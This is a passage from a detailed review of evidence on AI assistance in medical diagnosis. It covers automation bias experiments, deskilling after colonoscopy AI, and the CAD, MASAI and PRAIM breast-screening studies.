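1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A.

The first term is what the loss would be if the two really shared no clues, and the second is the penalty for overlap. Setting the two losses against each other shows that assistance does harm when

τ_A < (2λ − 1)(τ₀ + τ_H).

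If the human already knows fewer than half of the AI's clues, the right-hand side is negative and even a weak AI helps. Above half, a weak AI does harm and only a sufficiently strong one helps.

If the overlap is two thirds, and the prior knowledge and the doctor's clues each have a precision of 1, the AI makes the doctor worse until its own precision reaches 0.67. From there to about 1.11, the doctor with AI does better than either alone. Beyond 1.11, the doctor's double counting does more harm than the doctor's extra clues do good, and the AI does best by itself. If the overlap is above three quarters and the other two precisions are still 1, the doctor with AI never does better than both the doctor alone and the AI alone, however precise the AI is.

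A radiologist and an AI system that read the same X-ray probably use much of the same information, which is consistent with the harm that Agarwal and colleagues found. But the theory from Amin and colleagues cannot provide numbers for radiology, because they leave measuring this overlap to future work. They also assume that the human weighs the AI's accuracy correctly apart from counting the shared information twice, which the radiologists did not do.

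The theory also suggests that a better AI of the same kind would not remove the problem. If a system improves by getting more out of the same kind of images, radiologists will already have roughly the same share of its clues as before. Amin and colleagues propose training AI to predict what people miss, and Moehring suggested much the same to Krass. Such a system might be less accurate alone than one trained only for accuracy, but more useful to a radiologist.

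### Giving each case to the AI or to the radiologist

If radiologists combine the AI's reading with their own badly, one option is to have either the AI or the radiologist decide alone. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the results of having the AI read every X-ray first and using its output to assign the decision to the AI alone, a radiologist who hadn't seen the output, or a radiologist who had. They assumed that the AI's reading was free and a radiologist's cost $10. They inferred from the radiologists' choices that a false alarm was about half as bad as a missed finding.

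The best policy depends on the cost of a missed finding. For cloudy areas in the lungs, the AI should decide nearly every case if a miss costs less than $100. As that cost rises, more of the uncertain cases should go to radiologists, up to 51% of all cases, most of them to radiologists who don't see the AI's reading. The policy that makes the fewest costly errors would also save $4.90 per patient compared with having a radiologist read every X-ray.

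A radiologist with AI was rarely the best choice. The radiologists gained most from the AI when it was confident that nothing was there, but in those cases the AI alone did better still. When the AI was uncertain, the radiologists did better without it. If radiologists were ideal Bayesians, many more cases would go to a human who sees the AI's output, so training that corrected both errors could be very valuable.

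Under this policy, radiologists would not look at about half of the films, even when misses are very harmful. Nobody would catch the AI's mistakes on those films or use the patient's history, the only addition that made radiologists more accurate. Hospitals would also need permission to let software decide alone, while most approved products only assist.

The savings may be smaller in practice too. The calculation treats each finding separately, but one film can show several. If the AI gives a confident reading of the lungs but an uncertain one of the heart, a radiologist still has to examine the film. Radiologists who know that they receive only the harder films may also read them differently from those in the experiment. Agarwal and colleagues leave both complications to later work. They calculated their figures by recombining the experiment's data and did not run such a system. Breast-screening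 programmes have tested other ways of dividing cases on real patients.

### Which radiologists gain?

Agarwal and colleagues estimate that 48% of the radiologists became more accurate with AI. If a hospital could identify them in advance, it could give the AI only to them.

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, used data from 140 of the radiologists, across 15 findings, to look for ways to predict who would benefit from AI. Without AI, the radiologists' errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points. The effect of AI ranged from increasing a radiologist's error by 1.3 points to reducing it by 1.4. For judging whether an X-ray was abnormal, the effect ranged from an increase of 8.9 points to a reduction of 5.6. Years of experience, specialization in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not predict who would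 benefit.

Radiologists' skill did not predict how much they benefited from AI either. When Yu and colleagues measured skill and improvement on the same patients, weaker radiologists seemed to benefit more, but the association was no longer significant when they used different patients for the two measurements. Using the same patients can be misleading because a radiologist who has a bad run without AI looks unskilled and will probably do better on the next reading whatever help they get. The size of the AI's error in a given case was a much better predictor, because inaccurate predictions often misled the radiologists.

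Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalyzed data from all 227 radiologists in the same experiment and reached a partly different conclusion. The analysis added a second trait, how closely a radiologist's average confidence matched their actual accuracy. Less accurate radiologists gained more from AI than others with similarly realistic confidence, and radiologists with more realistic confidence gained more than others with similar accuracy. This makes sense because doctors need to know when their own reading is shaky to know when to take advice. An earlier experiment, in which members of the public judged whether people in photographs were over 21, found the same pattern.

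The differences are small. Accuracy across the 15 findings rose from 90.09% without AI to 90.61% with it, and a typical difference in either trait was associated with a further half to two thirds of a percentage point. Neither association was statistically significant in a subset of 140 radiologists meant to resemble the subset Yu and colleagues used. Martin reanalysed existing data, so the result still needs testing on new radiologists. For now, it is safer to follow Yu and colleagues' recommendation and measure how each radiologist performs with the AI on test cases before deciding whether to provide it.

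### Does automation neglect fade with practice?

The radiologists in the experiment had little time to get used to CheXpert. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists over more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an approved AI product for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year.

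Radiologists may have learned how far to trust the product, or they may have stopped questioning its findings. Agreement alone cannot show which happened, because it does not measure whether the findings were correct. Some radiologists rejected half of the AI's positive findings, while others accepted nearly all of them. The clearest benefit was higher output, since the number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled while patient mortality did not change.

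When a radiologist diagnosed a clot that the AI had not found, 54% of follow-up scans within 30 days showed no clot, according to both the radiologist and the AI. Some of the radiologists' initial diagnoses were probably mistaken, but others may have been correct, because treatment can dissolve a clot within a month.

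## What doctors do when the AI is wrong or withdrawn

Goldsmith-Pinkham's data on blood clots cannot show how often the radiologists accepted a wrong flag. Experimenters can measure this kind of error by taking cases with known answers, putting a wrong suggestion beside some of them and counting how often doctors accept it.

Automation bias has two forms, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls commission errors and omission errors. In a commission error, a doctor acts on wrong output despite having evidence against it, for example by calling a healthy woman back for tests because the software marked a harmless shadow. In an omission error, a doctor fails to act because the software gave no prompt, as when a radiologist misses a tumour that the software did not mark.

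### Following a wrong suggestion

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to sort mammograms (breast X-rays) into BI-RADS categories, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists believed a new AI system was suggesting a category for each image, but, as Sánchez points out, the system was simulated. Its suggestions were correct for the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. RSNA, the radiology society that published the study, gives the number of radiologists in each group in its press release, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

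| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience mattered a lot when the suggestions were wrong but little when they were right, although only five readers were very experienced. By these figures, the inexperienced readers got about 62% of the 40 mammograms right and the very experienced readers about 71%. A reader who copied every suggestion would have got 70% right.

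The drop of up to 60 points overstates the harm from wrong suggestions because it also includes the benefit of right ones. The researchers did not compare these results with reading without AI, according to the trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging. If an inexperienced radiologist would score 65% alone, right suggestions would add 15 points and wrong ones would take away 45. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a simulation in Milan in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammography examinations. They changed their decisions after deliberately wrong AI advice about a third of the time, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*.

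Doctors also follow wrong advice when they think it comes from a person. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and to 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who have less training in reading them. Each X-ray came with a short case description and a suggested diagnosis, which was wrong in two of the eight cases. Human experts prepared all the advice, but some doctors were told it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

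Both groups of doctors were much less accurate when given wrong advice, and labelling the advice as AI-generated made no significant difference to their diagnoses. Radiologists rated the same advice as poorer when it carried the AI label, but relied on it just as much. Doctors who say they distrust AI may therefore be just as likely to be misled by its errors. The researchers suspect anchoring, in which doctors look for evidence that fits the first diagnosis they see.

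In the two cases with bad advice, 28% of the radiologists gave a wrong diagnosis both times and 28% were right both times. Among the other doctors, 42% were wrong both times and 17% were right both times. Gaube and colleagues take this as a sign that some doctors are much more susceptible than others, but two cases are too few to show it. If every radiologist had a 50% chance of resisting each piece of bad advice, a quarter would be wrong twice and a quarter right twice by luck alone, close to the 28% observed for each. None of the traits the researchers measured predicted who would be misled.

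### Missing what the software missed

Omission errors need a different test because the AI's error is a missing mark. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eyes of ten readers from Britain's National Health Service breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 mammograms without AI and the same ones six weeks later with a commercial AI product. The set included 14 cancers that the product had failed to mark and 14 normal mammograms that it had wrongly marked.

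According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, readers' median sensitivity for the cancers the AI didn't mark fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Dratsch and colleagues didn't test readers without AI, so this comparison is better evidence that doctors can do worse with a faulty AI than with none.

The false marks did not mislead the readers, who correctly cleared 39% of the wrongly marked normal mammograms with AI, up from 21% without it. The product displays a suspicion score beside each mark, and low scores may have reassured the readers. Both changes could also have happened simply because the readers called fewer women back in the second round. The study design cannot rule this out because the readings with AI always came second.

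When an unmarked cancer was on the screen, readers with AI also looked at slightly fewer places, 0.44 per second against 0.47 without it, and for slightly less time at each. These differences seem too small to explain such a large fall in sensitivity. Some readers probably looked at the tumour but dismissed it because the software had not marked it.

### Twenty hours of training

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial run in Pakistan between June and August 2025. The 44 participating doctors had each completed 20 hours of training on the weaknesses of language models, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes for six vignettes and could consult diagnostic recommendations from GPT-4o along with their usual references. For half the doctors, the researchers deliberately put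 errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

Doctors given error-free AI recommendations averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given recommendations with errors in half of the cases averaged 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 points (interval 8.3 to 19.7). The share of correct first-choice diagnoses was 18.3 points lower in the second group. If the errors lowered reasoning scores only in the cases where they appeared, the average loss in those cases was about 28 points.

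Gaube and colleagues had suggested that doctors might rely on AI less if they saw its advice only on request. In this trial, doctors could choose whether to consult the AI, and about 70% in each group did, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had no group without AI and none without training, so it shows that trained doctors are still vulnerable to AI errors, but not whether training made them less vulnerable. GPT-4o is an old model, but this matters less than usual because people wrote the errors deliberately.

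### Why rare errors are harder to catch

The planted errors were more frequent than a hospital would probably accept in a product it bought. The advice was wrong in a quarter of cases in the study by Gaube and colleagues, in 30% in the study by Dratsch and colleagues, and in half of the flawed set in the Pakistan study. Rarer errors do less total harm, but a doctor is less likely to catch any particular one.

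In the example of 100 cases, where the AI was right in 90 and the doctor in 75, a doctor who judged four out of five disagreements correctly only matched the AI. Now let a better AI be right in 98 cases while the doctor stays at 75, and suppose the doctor alone would get one of the AI's two errors right. They still disagree 25 times, but the doctor is right in only one of those cases. With the same judgement as before, the doctor can expect 0.8 good overrulings and 4.8 bad ones:

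98 + 0.8 − 4.8 = 94.

The same checking that did no harm with the weaker AI now results in four fewer correct answers. This AI is right in 24 cases and wrong in one, so even a doctor certain to catch the error would have to accept at least 23 of the correct answers to match its score. The sensible policy is to defer nearly always, but a doctor who does so will miss the rare error.

The way attention works probably makes this worse. Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard Medical School professor quoted in Diagnostic Imaging (2025), notes that people searching for something miss it more often as it becomes rarer. He was speaking of disease in images, but an AI system's mistakes are also rare. Doctors in a trial with planted errors encounter several within an hour or so and may grow suspicious, whereas a doctor in a clinic may encounter none for weeks.

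### Do explanations protect doctors?

In the press release about his study, Dratsch suggested showing users how confident the system is and teaching them how it reaches its answers. Such explanations are meant to help doctors notice when the AI has reached an answer for a bad reason.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested how biased AI affects diagnosis by 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused a patient's breathing to fail. They saw two cases without AI, three with a standard model and three with a systematically biased model, which had a built-in tendency to err. Half of them also saw image-based explanations, which typically highlight the parts of an X-ray that most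 influenced the model's output.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The standard model raised this by 2.9 points, or by 4.4 with explanations. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 with explanations. The 2.3-point difference between the biased model's effects with and without explanations was not statistically significant (interval −2.7 to 7.2). Explanations may have reduced the harm modestly, but they did not remove it.

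The trial's unaided baseline makes it possible to estimate how much bad advice would cancel the benefit of AI. If a share x of the predictions shown without explanations came from the biased model, the average effect in points would be

2.9(1 − x) − 11.3x,

which becomes negative when x is above about 20%. Below that, clinicians would do better on average with the AI even though they fell for many of its errors, so automation bias does not rule out augmentation. (The sum assumes that they would respond to each prediction in the same way however many were biased.)

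Highlighting also added little in neurosurgery. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions and to 88.5% with both predictions and highlighting, but the additional gain from highlighting was not significant.

A language model can explain a diagnosis in words, which gives a doctor more to check. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases from a picture quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. One group worked without AI. The other groups saw either a GPT-4 diagnosis with little or no explanation, its ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or its step-by-step reasoning leading to one diagnosis.

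| Format | GPT-4 alone | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Followed GPT-4 when it was right | Followed GPT-4 when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% (80% anywhere on the list) | 2.5 points (not significant) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges in the last two columns depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. For the list, these columns count only agreement with its first entry.

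Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists find and correct the model's errors. Their figures support this only when the reasoning is compared with the list. Compared with radiologists who saw hardly any explanation, those who saw the reasoning accepted correct diagnoses more often but followed wrong ones about as often. *Explain To Decide* reported the same one-sided effect of explanations.

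The radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning also got better advice, because GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned that way. The advantage of this format remained after a statistical adjustment for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. It was not significant in the cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong, but this comparison excludes the cases where the format could matter most. Only 23 radiologists saw the reasoning, and GPT-4 alone outscored every group.

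The list made people most likely to accept wrong answers. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five possibilities can look complete, so a radiologist stops considering others.

### A traffic light beside the answer

A warning attached to a particular answer might work better than an explanation. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested such a warning with 72 doctors who had training in AI. Each worked through six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half the doctors also saw two accuracy cues: ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, and a rating of its recommendation for that case, shown with a coloured light.

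Lahore University of Management Sciences, which ran the trial, explains the calculation in its public registration. The software averages three confidence ratings for the recommendation, one each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 itself. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual test accuracy, green if it is exactly 100%, and orange if it is in between. For example, if the usual accuracy is 85% and the ratings are 60%, 70% and 80%, the average is 70% and the light is red.

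Qazi and colleagues report that doctors with the cues scored 7.6 points higher for diagnostic reasoning than those without (interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is the most direct evidence so far that on-screen cues can limit the damage from bad advice, though the benefit could be small.

It is less clear whether the cues would work on an AI system's own mistakes. The researchers wrote the errors into the recommendations, so GPT-5.1 was rating statements it might never have made. When a model produces a wrong answer itself, it may well rate that answer with high confidence, and other models trained on similar text may share the mistake. Three high ratings would then produce an orange or green light beside a wrong answer. A doctor who treated them as three independent confirmations would be committing correlation neglect.

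The usefulness of a warning also depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose a light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 20% of right ones. If half of 100 recommendations are wrong, as in the trial, the light turns red 50 times, and 40 of those warnings are correct. If only 10 are wrong, it turns red 26 times, and 8 of those warnings are correct. Doctors who find that most warnings are false may stop heeding them.

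The trial also tested both cues together, so it does not show which one helped. The general accuracy figure may have had no effect, or even done harm. Psychonomic Society's *Transparency in AI-assisted systems impacts human decisions* describes an experiment by Kunar, Montana and Watson (2024), in which more than 600 people without medical training looked for cancer in mammograms using software that was right 33%, 66% or 83% of the time. People who knew the software's accuracy were worse at telling cancers from normal images than people who did not, and at the two lower accuracy levels they also raised more false alarms. Doctors may respond differently, but the result is a reason to test the coloured light by itself.

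### When doctors lose the AI again

Working with AI every day may also change how doctors perform without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied how well doctors who regularly used AI to spot adenomas did in examinations without it.

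Budzyń and colleagues studied 1,443 patients examined without AI at four Polish centres, comparing the three months before the centres introduced the tool with the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. HMP Global Learning Network, a medical news publisher, gives a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for this six-point fall, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The fall remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex, which strongly affect how often doctors find adenomas.

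However, the study was observational, so anything else that changed when the centres adopted AI could have lowered the detection rate. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggested workload as one possible explanation in a comment to Science Media Centre UK, republished by Science Media Centre Spain (2025). The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the centres began using the tool, and busier doctors may find fewer growths whether or not they have used AI. Patients could also have differed in ways other than age and sex.

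Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may have become less attentive rather than less skilled. Doctors who are used to software that marks growths on the screen might search less carefully without it but still be able to recognize the growths they see. Three months seems a short time for an experienced doctor to forget what an adenoma looks like. A missed growth is equally bad for the patient either way, but inattention would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill, for instance with regular sessions without AI.

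AI can also help novices learn to diagnose. *Predictive AI Can Support Human Learning while Preserving Error Diversity* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports two randomized field experiments in which medical novices learned to diagnose lung cancer from CT scans. The AI gave a probability of cancer and usually pointed out six features of the scan. In the first experiment, novices who never had AI were right in 68% of practice cases. Those with AI only during training reached 71%, those with AI only during practice 75%, and those with it in both 81%, which is close to the lower end of the paper's estimated range for experienced radiologists.

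Only the group that trained with AI and then practised without it shows how much of the benefit lasted after the AI was removed, and its accuracy rose by just 3 points. The gain came from fewer false alarms. The novices in this group detected a smaller share of the actual cancers than the group that never had AI, by about 5 points, although this difference was of borderline significance. Fewer false alarms are a poor exchange for more missed cancers when a missed cancer is the worse mistake.

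The second experiment is stronger evidence that people learn from AI. One group had AI for the first 15 of 30 practice cases and then lost it. In the last 15 cases, these novices were 10 percentage points more accurate than novices who had never had AI, and the share of cancers they found was also 10 points higher. Another group, which had trained with the AI's probabilities but not the features, was 5 points more accurate when working alone.

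Using AI in practice also made the novices' mistakes less alike, which makes a second opinion more useful. He et al. simulated committees of three, in which the third member broke ties. Committees of novices without AI were 6 points less accurate than they would have been if their errors were independent. The shortfall was 2 or 3 points when the novices had used AI in practice, and 6 or 7 points when they had used it only in training.

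The colonoscopy study and the lung-cancer experiments are compatible, because a novice can learn from each case by comparing an uncertain reading with a mostly correct answer, while an experienced doctor who lets software search the screen has less to learn and may get less practice at searching. He and colleagues, who ran the lung-cancer experiments, think their novices learned because they had to work through the AI's output to reach their own diagnosis. They did not test this explanation or compare the AI with extra teaching from a person, and 15 unaided cases cannot show whether the improvement lasts.

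## AI in breast-cancer screening

The mammography experiments with planted errors used small sets of images in which cancers and software mistakes were both common. In a screening programme, most women feel well, and radiologists find cancer in about 5 of every 1,000. If a mammogram looks suspicious, the clinic recalls the woman for more images and perhaps a biopsy. Since the late 1990s, radiologists have had software to help them decide whom to recall. The first generation failed, but the second has produced some of the best evidence that AI can improve a medical decision.

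### Computer-aided detection in American clinics

The early software, called computer-aided detection (CAD), marked areas of a mammogram that might be cancer, and the radiologist decided what to do about each mark. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it in 1998 after promising results on test sets. Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, raised its payments for CAD in 2002. By 2008, radiologists were using it on 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms, at a cost of more than $400 million a year.

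Researchers followed 222,135 women at 43 ordinary screening centres in three states from 1998 to 2002. Seven of the centres introduced computer-aided detection (CAD) during that time. At those seven, recalls rose from 10.1% to 13.2% of mammograms and the biopsy rate rose by a fifth, but the number of cancers found barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening detects, rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but this could be chance because only 156 of the women screened with CAD had cancer. A later analysis of 1.6 million mammograms at 90 centres, summarized by NEJM Clinician, found a smaller rise in recalls, from 8.4% to 8.9%, and no change in sensitivity.

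Early studies of computer-aided detection (CAD) included film mammograms, and radiologists might have needed time to learn the software. In a larger comparison of digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, 271 radiologists read 495,818 with CAD and 129,807 without it. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without, specificity was nearly identical, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD made no difference. Among the 107 radiologists who worked both ways, the odds of catching a cancer were about half as high with CAD (odds ratio 0.53, confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97). The mammograms were not randomly assigned, so radiologists may have used CAD more often on the harder ones. They may also have searched less carefully where the software had left no mark.

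*Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* describes a test in which 19 radiologists read 120 mammograms, 31 of them from women who developed cancer before their next screening. CAD made an average of 2.8 marks per woman and falsely marked 82% of the mammograms without cancer. With its help, the radiologists caught 42% of the cancers instead of 32%, but all 19 recalled more women, and the share of healthy women recalled rose from 17% to 24%.

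At that rate, screening 1,000 women would produce about 2,800 marks, nearly all of them false, because only about five of the women have detectable cancer. A radiologist who correctly dismissed 99% of the false marks would still act on about 28 of them, and might also start to dismiss the few marks that show real cancers.

### How the Swedish trial divided the mammograms

European programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram. Pooled studies suggest that the second reader finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women, but this doubles the work, and many countries are short of breast radiologists. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) reported the first results of Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), a randomized trial that used AI to decide which mammograms needed the second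 reader.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southern Sweden to standard double reading or to AI-supported reading. In the AI group, a commercial system called Transpara triaged the mammograms by giving each a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read the 7.2% that scored 10.

The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 to 10, the software also circled suspicious areas and rated each from 1 to 98, but the radiologists were supposed to read the mammogram before switching the circles on. The software also flagged women in the top 1% of risk, whom radiologists were to recall unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. Difficult cases in either group could go to a meeting of two radiologists. The same 16 radiologists read for both groups, rolling a die before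 each session to decide which group's mammograms to read.

Lång and colleagues deliberately showed the score early to exploit the bias it would create. A radiologist who knows that a mammogram is low-risk should be less likely to raise a false alarm, and one who knows that it is high-risk should search harder.

### What MASAI found

The first analysis, of about 80,000 women, was a safety check. The researchers could have stopped the trial if AI-supported reading had found only 3 cancers per 1,000 women. It found 6.1, compared with 5.1 for double reading, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) then reported cancer detection for all the women in the trial, and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the main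 outcome.

That outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. They tend to be more dangerous than cancers found at screening. Some grow too fast for any screening to catch, but in 20–30% of cases the earlier mammogram showed highly suspicious signs.

| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Double reading | Result of the comparison |
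|---|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 | |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 | 44.2% fewer |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 | no significant difference |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 | no significant difference |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 | 29% more, significant |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 | non-inferior, not superior |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% | significantly higher |
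| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% | no significant difference |

The researchers designed the trial to test whether AI-supported reading was non-inferior to double reading, which they defined in advance as no more than a 20% increase in interval cancers. The observed rate was 12% lower with AI-supported reading, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The upper limit was just below the 20% margin, so AI-supported reading met the criterion for non-inferiority. A planned test of superiority on the same outcome was not significant (p = 0.41), so the 12% fall reported in headlines could easily be due to chance. Detection, recalls and sensitivity were secondary outcomes, which the researchers tested for a difference in either direction.

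The reduction in radiologists' workload is the least disputed result. Lång and colleagues estimated that one radiologist reading 50 mammograms an hour would have needed 4.6 months to do the readings avoided among the first 80,000 women, though nobody timed the radiologists.

### A German study in which radiologists chose

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, a much larger study of 461,818 women at 12 sites in the German screening programme from 2021 to 2023. Vara, which makes the AI system, employed some of the authors.

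Two radiologists still read every mammogram. The software tagged more than half of the mammograms as normal. Its "safety net" covered the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist judged one of these clear, an alert showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to look again.

Radiologists chose, mammogram by mammogram, whether to use the AI viewer or the usual one, so women were not randomly assigned to AI. Radiologists could also see the "normal" tag before choosing. Some read the normal mammograms quickly in the AI viewer and then switched to the usual viewer for the rest, partly because the AI viewer at first could not enlarge all four images at once. As a result, the AI group contained easier mammograms. Eisemann and colleagues had to replace their original analysis with a weighting method that compares mammograms with the same tag and the same pair of readers.

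Before this correction, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 6.0 without. After it, the figures were 6.7 and 5.7, a rise of 17.6% (interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The correction changed the recall result even more, from a higher rate with AI (44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4) to a slightly lower one (37.4 against 38.3). The researchers checked the method in simulations and with a placebo analysis, which correctly showed almost no effect. The method still cannot correct for reasons that nobody recorded, so PRAIM is weaker evidence than MASAI that AI leaves recalls unchanged.

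### Are the extra cancers worth finding?

Some breast cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause a woman any trouble. Finding such a cancer is called overdiagnosis, and it can lead to surgery, radiotherapy and years of worry for no benefit. Nobody can tell which cancers are overdiagnosed, so researchers look at the types that screening finds. The cancers thought most likely to be overdiagnosed are in situ cancers, which have not spread beyond the milk ducts or lobules where they began, especially low-grade ones, whose cells look least abnormal.

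In MASAI, AI-supported reading found 76 more cancers than double reading, 53 invasive and 23 in situ. Hernström and colleagues stress that low-grade cancers in the ducts did not increase, and that AI-supported reading found 16 invasive cancers of the aggressive triple-negative type, against 6 with double reading. An expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, takes the many small invasive tumours as a sign of benefit rather than overdiagnosis. But small invasive tumours can be overdiagnosed, and 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were grade I, the slowest-growing kind.

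The published rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other group. Including the cancers found at screening, doctors diagnosed about 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other. With random assignment, chance alone would seldom produce a gap of 65. So most of the extra cancers found at screening would not otherwise have appeared as interval cancers during the study. Either AI-supported reading found them before a later screening would have, or they would never have surfaced.

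Overdiagnosis also raises sensitivity, because an overdiagnosed cancer counts as one that screening caught. Without the 65 extra cancers, sensitivity in the AI group would be 76.9%, and a little more than half of the improvement would disappear.

If AI-supported reading leads to earlier diagnosis, large tumours should become rarer. Doctors found 82 tumours bigger than 2 centimetres in the AI group, at screening or between rounds, and 96 in the other group. The difference is encouraging, but chance could easily explain it. The next screening round could provide more evidence. If the extra cancers in the AI group were caught early, that group should have fewer cancers than the other in the next round, provided that radiologists read both groups' mammograms in the same way.

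PRAIM gives more reason to worry about overdiagnosis. In situ cancers of the ducts rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women, more than half of the total increase. Invasive cancers rose only from 4.8 to 5.2, which was not statistically significant. Eisemann and colleagues themselves raised the possibility of overdiagnosis, and they did not yet have data on interval cancers.

Neither study shows whether fewer women die. Mammography screening reduces deaths from breast cancer, but finding more cancers does not necessarily save more lives. Lång and colleagues mention digital breast tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography that finds more cancers than standard mammography but has not been convincingly shown to reduce interval cancers. So far, the AI trials show better recall decisions, as judged by biopsy results. A benefit to women's health is plausible but unproven.

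### Why did it work this time?

The narrowness of the task cannot fully explain the results, since CAD had the same task. The obvious additional explanation is a better model. CAD marked most normal mammograms, while MASAI's software was set to show marks on only about 30% of all mammograms. But neither MASAI nor PRAIM compared one model with another, and the American CAD results came from clinics that recalled about 10% of women, compared with 2% in Sweden. Further improvements to the model may also bring limited gains. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of one commercial system. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but both versions gave it to only about 45% of interval cancers.

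CAD looked better as a replacement for a second radiologist. American clinics typically added it to a single radiologist and compared the result with that radiologist alone. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*, a randomized trial, instead compared one radiologist using CAD with two radiologists, and concluded that this arrangement could be an alternative to double reading. The older software might therefore have saved some of the labour that MASAI saved.

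The AI group in MASAI had fewer second readings, so they do not explain its higher detection rate. The trial concentrated second readings on the mammograms where most of the cancers were. Among the first 80,000 women, 85% of the cancers found in the AI group were in mammograms with a score of 10. Mammograms scored 1 to 7 yielded one cancer per 5,000, so a second reader would have found almost no additional cancers among them.

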